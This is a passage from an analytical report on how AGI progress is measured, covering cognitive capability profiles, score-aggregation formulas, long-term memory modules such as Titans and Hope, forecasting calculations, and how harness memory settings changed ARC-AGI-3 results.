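| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

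These scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra. At the time, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

Many of the points come in steps, which can hide progress. For induction, a model has to find the rule behind a pattern of shapes, presented in words or pictures. In each format, it earns nothing below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th to the 90th, and two above that. A component that lifted a model from the 10th percentile to the 45th would add no points, while one that lifted it from the 45th to the 55th would add one. Similarly, a model earns the four points for avoiding hallucinations only if its hallucination rate on a set of factual questions is below 5%. GPT-5 scored zero here, but it may still have improved greatly on GPT-4.

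### How to test long-term storage

In the storage domain, a model can earn four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one test, the model reads a new 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. Other tests require it to reproduce a limerick, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier, or keep signing off a user's emails correctly without a reminder.

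The delay is usually "48 hours' worth of experiences", and sometimes a week's. An idle model receives no new material that could confuse it, so the test requires two days' worth of other material. The evaluator also has to start a new session, which removes the story from the context window, and disable external tools such as internet search.

Under these rules, a memory module that stored only text could earn roughly six of the ten points, since the other four mostly involve faces, voices, films and diagrams. How to score a module that saves notes in a file and searches them later is less clear. It might answer every question about the story, but an evaluator who regarded the file as an external tool would turn off access to it.

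### When one ability masks the lack of another

The new session matters because a long context window can otherwise pass for long-term memory, the "capability contortion" described earlier. If an assistant without long-term memory takes in 100,000 tokens every working day, it can still pass a test on the first afternoon by answering questions about that morning from its window, but after ten days the window would have to hold a million tokens.

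Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar substitution when a model looks facts up in a database. They argue that this masks the fact that the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training and has no lasting store of its own experiences that it can update. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

A workaround can fill a gap or merely hide it, depending on the task. A long context window may do everything a long-term memory could for someone who needs help with one contract, but it probably won't for a project that lasts three months. The warning therefore applies most strongly when a developer demonstrates a component on short tasks and makes claims about long ones.

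### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a similar scheme at Google DeepMind. They argue that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
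- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The last two of the ten faculties are problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues call them composite because each draws on several of the others. The researchers would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware.

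"Attention" here means concentrating on what matters, ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected changes. To score on it, a system has to show, for example, that it can follow one speaker while others are talking. A transformer does not get credit just for having a mechanism called attention.

The two frameworks treat memory differently. Burnell and colleagues drop the division into short-term and long-term memory because it describes the human brain and may not apply to machines. They ask how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately, whatever mechanism it uses. A long context window therefore counts as memory for as long as it works. They also separate memory from learning. A system fails at learning if it cannot take in a new fact, and at memory if it takes the fact in but later loses it.

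Their evaluation protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system several tasks for each faculty, varying the difficulty and format. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an outside party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
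3. For each faculty, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms, and estimate how uncertain the figure is.

Burnell and colleagues expect that a system scoring above the sample median in all ten faculties would do well in many real situations. But they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from a system at the 99th percentile in all ten.

Percentiles make scores easy to understand, but they can hide how much a component improved a system. Suppose a system remembers 4 words from a list of 20, and a new module raises that to 9. If nearly every adult remembers at least 10, the system has more than doubled its recall but is still at the bottom of the human range. If it then improves from 9 to 12, it may overtake half the adults tested. Researchers therefore need the raw scores as well to judge the module.

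Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles only with hypothetical systems. They found few good tests for several faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 public competition to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The results may have been uneven. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, published by nocode.tech, reports that critics dismissed one of the top prize winners as AI-generated, but the article is a weak source for such a serious charge.

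In November 2026, DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, not just once. This is relevant to one source of uncertainty that Burnell and colleagues identified: the same system can give very different answers to the same task. The exam does not profile the ten faculties.

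### How much one ability counts

The scores of GPT-5 show how much depends on the formula. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ten domains stand at 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, in the order of the table above. Suppose a new component raises long-term storage from 0 to 100 and changes nothing else. With sᵢ for the score in domain i and wᵢ for its weight, three ways to combine the scores are:

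weighted average = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ, where the weights add up to 1

minimum = the smallest sᵢ

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

| Formula | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 57 | 67 | 10 |
| Average with 25% for storage, the rest shared equally | 47.5 | 72.5 | 25 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 61 | 61 |

The minimum stops at 30 because speed is now the weakest domain. The geometric mean starts at zero because a single zero makes the product zero. If storage stayed at zero, a component that raised speed from 30 to 100 would add 7 points to the equal-weight average, but the minimum and the geometric mean would both stay at zero.

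The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the storage score from 0 to 30 lifts the mean from 0 to 54, and raising storage from 30 to 100 adds only another 7 points. A developer who added a poor memory module could therefore truthfully report an enormous gain in the overall score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the plain average rewards specialists and hides severe weaknesses. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes all three formulas, with n for the number of domains:

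M(p) = (Σ sᵢ^p / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as p becomes very negative. Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1 and gets 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0, but the result depends on the number chosen. With ten domains and one zero, making the replacement a thousand times smaller would halve the score.

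Fourati points out that the combined score of 24 is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities have no common unit, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

Each formula for combining the scores assumes something about tasks. Suppose each score were the chance that the system copes when a task needs that ability. If every task needed just one ability and all ten came up equally often, the improved GPT-5 would succeed on 67% of tasks, which is the ordinary average. If every task needed all ten and failures were independent, it would succeed on less than 1%, the product of the ten chances. The geometric mean of 61 is the tenth root of that product, so it can be fairly high even when the system almost always fails. Real work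 falls between these two cases, though it would be closer to the second if the cognitive synergy hypothesis is right.

### Human abilities and machine abilities

Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that psychological tests assume a human adult is taking them. An employer who tests an applicant's planning doesn't check whether she can recognise a chair in a cluttered room, but a machine might plan well and fail to recognise the chair. The tests are also short, and their questions or close copies of them have probably appeared in training data.

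This objection applies only partly to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They compare AI with a well-educated adult, so a list of what adults can do is a sensible checklist even if machine abilities cluster differently. They also accept that reasoning tests, which predict much else about people, may not predict as much about AI. The objection is stronger when evaluators use a few tests to stand for a whole ability. Success at remembering word lists suggests that a person has a good memory for other things too, but a machine may need a separate test for each.

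Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities that don't fit into their taxonomy. Some systems already use lasers to perceive their surroundings, which people cannot do.

Prunty and colleagues keep the idea of a profile but build it from existing AI benchmarks. They use a language model, which can rate far more questions than experts could, to score how much each question demands of 18 capabilities. The scores run from 0 to 5 and follow criteria written by experts. Prunty and colleagues then estimate the level of demand at which a system begins to fail. They compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts. The 18 capabilities still come largely from research on people, so the method doesn't show whether they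 are the right ones for machines.

### Weights and overlapping abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weight their ten domains equally because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. But the weight of each ability then depends on how they divide the domains. Memory takes up three domains and reasoning one. If they merged memory storage with retrieval and kept the weights equal, each of the nine domains would be worth about 11.1 points, and perfect storage, as half of one domain, would be worth about 5.6 points instead of 10. Within the domains, speech recognition is worth four points and planning one, so a component that made planning perfect could directly add at most one point.

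Prunty and colleagues offer a way to make weights less arbitrary. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. The resulting weights have a clear meaning, but they apply to those jobs, not to intelligence in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, since the total could mislead. Readers can then apply their own weights, but the profile doesn't establish which of two systems is closer to AGI when one remembers better and the other reasons better.

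The abilities also overlap, so an improvement in one can raise the score for another. GPT-5's better handling of long texts raised its reading score but not its score for working memory with text, because the working memory test uses short lists and GPT-4 already had full marks. Better storage might also help a system adapt to feedback. If so, a calculation that holds the other nine domains fixed would understate the value of better storage.

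### From an ability back to a component

A profile measures what a system can do but does not identify which part is responsible. Burnell and colleagues chose this approach to avoid favouring any design. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and its harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps or discards its history and carries out its actions. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. If a developer releases a new model, a new harness and a new memory module together, a higher memory score could come from any of them.

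Researchers can still use a profile to test a component by running the full set of tests with and without it. Suppose a system scores 67 with its memory module and 57 without it, and the whole difference is in storage. That supports the claim that the module supplies that ability. If the system scores 65 when an ordinary file of notes replaces the module, then 8 of the 10 points come from having any store, and only 2 from the module's design. Outsiders often can't run this comparison because, as Burnell and colleagues note, developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate.

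## Long-term memory modules and forecasts of general intelligence

GPT-5's zero for long-term storage reflects what many forecasters consider the main gap in current models, the lack of continual learning. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill during use, without a separate round of training and without losing what was already known. Researchers often name it as a major missing component, according to the abstract of the 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

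If the gap is as important as they think, a memory module that fills it should bring forecasts of AGI forward. Researchers at Google have published two prominent candidates, Titans and Hope.

### How Titans stores what it reads

A transformer's weights stay the same while it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small neural network whose weights change with the text, so that the weights themselves serve as the memory. For each token, the model does the following:

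1. It computes a key and a value, as in attention.
2. It feeds the key to the memory network and measures how far the output is from the value.
3. It calculates how changing each of the memory's weights would affect this error. Behrouz and colleagues call the result, a gradient, the "surprise".
4. It changes the weights to reduce the error, adds part of the previous change, and lets the old contents fade a little.

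To recall something, the model feeds a query to the memory network and leaves the weights alone. With M for the memory, k for the key and v for the value, the update is:

error = ‖M(k) − v‖²

S(t) = η × S(t−1) − θ × gradient of the error

M(t) = (1 − α) × M(t−1) + S(t)

A familiar token changes the memory less than an unexpected one. For example, a memory could have a single weight, M, that starts at 0, with θ set to 0.25 and η and α set to 0. When it first receives a key of 1 and a value of 4, the gradient is 2 × (M − 4), or −8, so the weight rises to 2. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is −4 and the weight rises to 3. A third repetition of the pair would start from there, with a gradient of −2, and raise the weight to 3.5.

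The term with η, called momentum, carries part of each change over to the next token. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to the way a startling event makes people remember the whole period that follows. But the formula only keeps writing the startling token into memory, and does not by itself make later tokens leave a stronger trace. The name "surprise" is a good candidate for McDermott's list of wishful mnemonics.

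Ordinary training sets everything else, including how the model computes keys and values and how quickly it forgets. The complete system also applies attention to a limited stretch of text. In the version called Memory as a Context, the model divides the text into segments, retrieves related material from the memory, and places that material before the current segment before applying attention.

### What Titans achieved

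Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on 15 or 30 billion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest models on eight tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.6 |
| TTT, an earlier memory that updates its weights during use | 47.3 (printed), 49.4 (recalculated) |
| Gated DeltaNet-H2, recurrent layers with attention | 51.4 |
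| Titans, memory alone | 51.5 |
| Titans, Memory as a Context | 52.5 |

The printed average for TTT does not match its eight scores, which average 49.4. With the corrected average, the memory module leads TTT by about 2 points instead of 4. This matters because TTT is the closest relative of Titans, and Behrouz and colleagues use the comparison to argue for momentum and forgetting.

The differences were much larger on long texts. When the models had to find a word hidden in 16,000 tokens, Titans with Memory as a Context succeeded 95.2% of the time, while TTT and two other recurrent models scored zero. This comparison left out the most important rival, a transformer with full attention. On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through very long documents, a small Titans model beat GPT-4. In the main comparison, however, Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned Titans, but not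 GPT-4, for the benchmark.

They also ablated the memory, using the version without attention:

| Version | Common-sense reasoning | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 47.8 | 92.7 |
| Linear memory instead of a deep network | 47.0 | 85.3 |
| No forgetting | 45.1 | 85.6 |
| No momentum | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| No convolution, a routine way to mix neighbouring tokens | 45.8 | 90.3 |

The memory's depth and forgetting mechanism matter most for long texts, as one would expect. On common-sense reasoning, the convolution, a routine component, matters almost as much as momentum. But no row of the ablation table shows what happens if the memory stops updating during use, and this updating is what distinguishes Titans from an ordinary network.

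The January preprint claimed that Titans was more effective than transformers and could handle over 2 million tokens. The abstract of the conference version (Behrouz et al., 2025) claims only that Titans is effective compared to the baselines and scales to larger context windows.

### An independent reimplementation

Google had not released the code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans from the description. They had to guess several details, such as whether the memory block is a single encoder or a layer that can be stacked.

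The memory helped in both of Di Nepi and colleagues' ablations. When the task was to predict which film a person would watch next, adding the memory to Titans raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, an established recommender, scored 0.45. When the task was to guess hidden words in news articles, Titans did about as well as an ordinary transformer and slightly better than it did without its memory. Di Nepi and colleagues explain that Titans loses information by cutting its input into chunks, and the memory recovers some of it. In these experiments, then, the memory mostly made up for a loss caused by the rest of the design. Longer chunks also made up for it, but required more computation.

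They then ran the test missing from the original ablations, freezing the rest of the trained model and letting only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly lowered it. Perhaps the frozen parts could not use what the memory had learned. The models were very small and correctly predicted only about one hidden word in twenty, so this is weak evidence about a large model. But of these experiments, this one most directly tested whether the memory can learn by itself, and the result was negative.

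### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as a system with two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every token but keeps nothing after the context ends, while the feed-forward networks hold knowledge from training and stay fixed afterward. The paper's continuum memory system adds intermediate speeds through a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different intervals.

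If one network updates every 512 tokens, another every 2,048 and a third every 8,192, then over 8,192 tokens they update 16 times, 4 times and once. If new text overwrites a fact in the fastest network, a slower one may still hold it. Hope combines this chain of networks with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its own keys, values and learning rates. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and replaces only the feed-forward networks.

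The researchers trained Hope from scratch at two sizes and averaged the scores on eight tests:

| Model | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 |

Hope's lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 points at the smaller model size to 4.7 at the larger. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger models also had more than three times as much training text.

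Transformers were still better at looking things up. On one test of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9. Hope-Attention roughly matched the transformer in finding items in 16,000 tokens, and their scores differed by less than 4 points on five of six tasks. On the sixth and easiest task, finding a passkey, Hope-Attention scored 100 and the transformer 79.8.

Removing the continuum memory from Hope lowered its reasoning score by only 0.8 points, from 58.1 to 57.3. These tests do not require continual learning, so they barely test the module's main purpose. In a better experiment, Behrouz and colleagues took versions of Llama 3, an existing language model, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced the feed-forward networks with the continuum memory and trained the modified models on another 15 billion tokens. They gave the unmodified models the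 same extra training, which makes them a good baseline. The modified models were better at sorting customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories that were introduced in stages.

In the most striking test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. Hope did as well as the baseline or better when the models learned each language separately. When they learned the two in sequence, the baseline lost most of its gains. Hope forgot less with each added level of memory, and with three it nearly matched the baseline's scores for learning the languages separately. This supports the attribution claim well, because the benefit grew with the number of memory levels.

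Google's announcement made stronger claims than the paper. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks ruins performance on old ones, and as a robust foundation for closing the gap with the human brain. In the paper, the researchers write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something.

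### Whether the memory outlasts the session

The "long-term" memory in Titans is long compared with an attention window. Behrouz and colleagues write in *Nested Learning* that knowledge acquired by such modules "does not persist once the current context is removed". *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the same kind of memory, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because the model normally keeps no lasting skill once the memory is cleared.

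A module that the developer clears after every session would fail the storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, which check recall in a new session after two days' worth of other material. Developers could save the changed weights instead, but they would then need to show that the module can still recall a story after two days' worth of further updates, with a forgetting mechanism running throughout. The experiments on Titans and Hope don't test this, because they measure retention within a text or a series of learning tasks.

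Speed is another obstacle. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* describes Titans as part of an effort to combine the speed of recurrent networks with the accuracy of transformers. But Li, Behrouz and colleagues write in *TNT* (2025) that models of this kind do not yet match the best transformers and are prohibitively slow to train. Large chunks speed up training but lower performance. *TNT* proposes training the model for speed first, then fine-tuning it with small chunks.

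The trade-off remained in October 2026. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies such a memory to learning from recorded decisions. It describes work on video that used chunks of up to a million tokens by ignoring the order within each chunk, but its own tasks require remembering the order.

### The case for a continual learning overhang

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest case for shorter forecasts. It argues that language models already have two superhuman memories, the knowledge in their weights and a context window that can hold a 300-page book. Nothing connects them, so a model loses whatever it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. The post uses "overhang" to mean ability that already exists but can't be used until this one connection is made. If Titans or Hope provides the connection, progress could come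 quickly, because developers have already built the rest.

The author compares this to the arrival of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months over six years, and about every four to five months since 2024. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the acceleration, and the author thinks continual learning could cause another. Today's agents repeatedly summarise their own work to fit it into the context window, and they lose details each time. A model that learned from its work could stay on course for weeks.

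The post's author acknowledged that the largest Titans experiment used only 760 million parameters and had found no one applying the method with more computation, though Google's Jeff Dean had mentioned that future Gemini models might incorporate it. The author also expected the method to be expensive to run, because serving many users at once is much harder when each user has different weights than when they all share the same ones. Early customers might therefore be firms that pay for one model trained continually on their own code and documents.

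A commenter on the post suggested why small experiments might understate what these modules can do. Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but it is trained on books and documents, which rarely show anyone failing, getting feedback and improving. The module's benefit would then depend strongly on suitable training data, and testing it without that data would reveal little. This explanation is plausible, but it could also be used to excuse a negative result, so it needs to be tested in an experiment with suitable data.

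### Three reasons for doubt

Some people doubt that the gap matters in practice. *When Memories Get Good* argues with fair confidence that a context window and external memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Products already save user profiles, search old documents and load instruction files at the start of a session. The overhang post treats this view as a serious possibility, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but says that notes probably cannot give a model new concepts. If notes are enough, a better memory module would make systems cheaper or more convenient without bringing AGI much closer.

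Others accept that the gap matters but doubt that researchers have been closing it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that people are still better than AI at continual learning. If so, a module could do well on the field's usual benchmarks without solving the important problems.

It remains uncertain whether memory is the last obstacle. The overhang argument depends on the explicit assumption that no other major obstacle appears. In the 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 received three zeros besides the one for long-term storage. Newer models may have improved on these, but a forecaster still has to estimate how many gaps remain.

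### How much a solved component shortens the wait

Suppose general intelligence needs k more components, and separate teams work on all of them at once. Suppose also that each team's waiting time is independent and exponential with rate r, so its chance of success in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. The average wait for one component is then 1/r.

With k teams at work, successes arrive at a rate of kr, so the average wait for the first is 1/(kr). Then k − 1 teams remain, and the next success takes 1/((k − 1)r) on average. Adding the waits until the last team finishes gives:

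expected wait = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / r

Suppose separate teams work on five missing components at the same time, and each component is solved independently at a constant rate r. The expected wait until all five are solved is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/r, or about 2.283/r. For four components it is about 2.083/r, so solving one of the five shortens the expected wait by 0.2/2.283, or about 9%. The reduction is small because the last component to be solved is usually one of the other four. If researchers must solve k components one after another, the expected wait is k/r, and solving one of five shortens it by 20%. If only one component is missing, solving it ends the wait.

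These figures assume a component that definitely works. A small experiment only changes the probability that it will. Suppose a forecaster gives a new memory module a 10% chance of working at full scale. Suppose a module that will work has a 90% chance of succeeding in a small experiment, and one that won't has a 50% chance. After a success, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(works | success) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 17%

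The probability rises by about 6.7 percentage points. To find the effect on the forecast, multiply this rise by the time a working module would save. With an average wait of five years per component, the results are:

| | Five in parallel | Five in sequence | Only one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait if the module fails | 11.4 years | 25 years | 5 years |
| Expected wait if it works | 10.4 years | 20 years | 0 years |
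| Change in the forecast after one small success | 24 days | 4 months | 4 months |

All these numbers are illustrative, including the prior, the five years and the five components. The calculation assumes that a module working at scale supplies all the missing memory. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the changes in the bottom row are half as large.

The assumption of equal rates matters a great deal. Suppose memory would take 20 years on average and each of the other four components 5 years. If all five are developed in parallel, the expected wait is 22.8 years, and solving memory cuts it by 54%, to 10.4 years. Forecasters who think memory is by far the hardest problem should therefore shorten their forecasts much more after a real solution than those who think it is one of several similarly hard problems.

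The forecast also depends on whether the components are independent. If continual learning made researchers or their AI systems twice as fast at finding the other four components, solving it would cut the original 11.4 years to 5.2, also a 54% reduction. The overhang argument depends either on a speedup like this or on memory being the only major gap.

The most important number in judging a single experiment is the chance that a module succeeds even though it won't work at scale. We assumed 50% in the example, but the true figure for published results may be higher, because researchers mostly publish successes. Narang and colleagues in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues in a separate study in 2026, found that most of the transformer modifications they retested did not help. If the chance is 80%, a success raises the probability that the module will work at scale from 10% to only 11%, compared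 with 67% if the chance is 5%.

Forecasters can learn more from a test if modules that will not work rarely pass it. For example, an outside team could train a much larger model, save its updated memory, and question it in a new session after it has processed two days of other material. If 80% of the modules that will work would pass this test and only 10% of the others would, a pass would raise the probability that a module will work from 17% to about 62%.

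## Memory handling and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

Titans and Hope build a memory into the network. In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the models. They changed the harness, the software around the model, so that the model kept more of its earlier work between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

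When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every one of its unexplained games and frontier models scored 0.26%.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the number of actions a model takes relative to the human baseline. Only actions in the game count. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) explains that the scoring rules let a model reason for any length of time without losing points.

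Later levels count for more. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, reports a run in which a model cleared the first five of six levels and scored 71.43. That is what it would get if the levels had weights of 1 to 6 and it matched the human baseline on all five:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 15/21 = 71.43%

With these weights, three levels are worth 6/21 of the score, or 28.6%. A model that improves from three levels to six clears twice as many, but its score is 3.5 times as high. A tripled score therefore needn't mean that a model clears three times as many levels.

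### What the two harnesses keep

Models such as Sol write private reasoning before they reply. Suppose that on its tenth move a model works out that touching a blue tile rotates a key, and that the key has to match the door. Whether it still knows this on the eleventh move depends on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness works like this:

1. It sends the model the current board as text, along with earlier boards and the model's earlier visible replies.
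2. The model reasons in private, then replies with an action. The instructions invite it to add anything it wants to carry forward.
3. The harness carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A note in one of those turns is lost unless the model has repeated it since.

ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, changes the last two steps by using features from the model's developer. With retained reasoning, the harness sends the private reasoning back with the next request, so the model can continue its plan about the blue tile. With compaction, the model replaces an overlong conversation with a summary and continues from there.

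Neither feature changes the model's weights, so neither is continual learning. Compaction also loses information. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for that model, that a summary can leave out why an earlier attempt failed. OpenAI gave its programming tool Codex notes that carry over between context windows, and kept the earlier windows searchable.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

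OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment from July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness. Its score rose to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

The drop in output suggests that the settings helped by reducing repeated reasoning. OpenAI's researchers saw that in the official harness, Sol thought for a long time before every action because it had to interpret the game again. When it kept its reasoning, it thought less per move and followed more coherent strategies.

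The experiment is good evidence that the two settings together raise the score, though OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own software. It can't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reported only their combined effect.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

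| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Raising effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Adapter. The interaction is therefore −25.6 points, meaning that effort and the Adapter together add that much less than the sum of their separate gains.

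Reasoning may still matter considerably once a model has a good memory. With the Adapter, Astra was already within 3.3 points of the maximum score of 100%, so more effort could add little. Maximum effort removes 42% of the missing points with the Standard harness (from 64.8 to 37.3) and 58% with the Adapter (from 3.3 to 1.4), so by that measure effort helps more with the Adapter. Only a harder test could settle how much reasoning matters when memory is good.

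Chance also affects these figures, because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead of averaging several. With the Adapter, high effort did better than maximum. A difference of 1.9 points may be due to chance. The 27.5-point gain also depends on the starting point, because Astra did much worse with low effort than with none. With the Standard harness, the gain from low to maximum is 45.2 points.

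The bottom row may help separate the effects of the two settings. If Astra produced little private reasoning with effort set to "none", the Adapter had little to retain, and most of the 61.5 points must have come from compaction or some other difference. This is a guess, because ARC Prize compared only the complete harnesses.

### Separating compaction from retained reasoning

Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to separate the components by having Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash play four of the public games with four versions of the harness.

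| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Retained | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses. Removing the one-sentence invitation from the instructions reversed half of that gain, but retaining reasoning more than made up for the loss.

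When an experiment changes components one after another, the gain measured for each can depend on the order. Retained reasoning adds 35.5 points to a harness that doesn't prompt the model to take notes. It might add much less to one that does, since notes and retained reasoning can preserve the same plan, but Lencevicius did not test that combination.

Each average rests on one counted run per game, which Lencevicius acknowledges is a small sample. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. One run of the third version failed for a technical reason after clearing five levels, and its replacement cleared only three. Counting the failed run lowers retained reasoning's share of the gap from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to help. The evidence that summaries help a lot is fairly convincing for this model and these games,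 but the size of the benefit from retained reasoning is uncertain.

In Lencevicius's games, the model compacted its history about once every six steps, so the summaries could have affected the results. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, points out that removing a module is informative only if the module acts. If it acts in 5% of episodes, removing it can change the outcome in at most 5% of them. In one harness from that study, the safeguards against endless loops never intervened.

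In a second experiment by Lencevicius, forgetting a fact did harm only when the model couldn't look it up again. A small OpenAI model saw a fact early in a task and needed it much later. When the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the full history, it succeeded every time, whether or not it could look the fact up. An Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

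ARC-AGI-3 falls between these conditions. A player who forgets what the blue tile does can often touch it again, but the extra action lowers the score. Something that appeared only on an earlier level may no longer be accessible.

Gemini's results in ARC Prize's published runs fit this explanation. With the Standard harness, it cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached but 58% of those from the fourth onward. With the Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. The late levels also carry the most weight, which magnifies the effect on the score. Lencevicius warns, however, that these percentages mostly reflect where each run stopped, since a model plays the levels in order and fails at most one per game.

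### The 99.95% for Claude Opus 5

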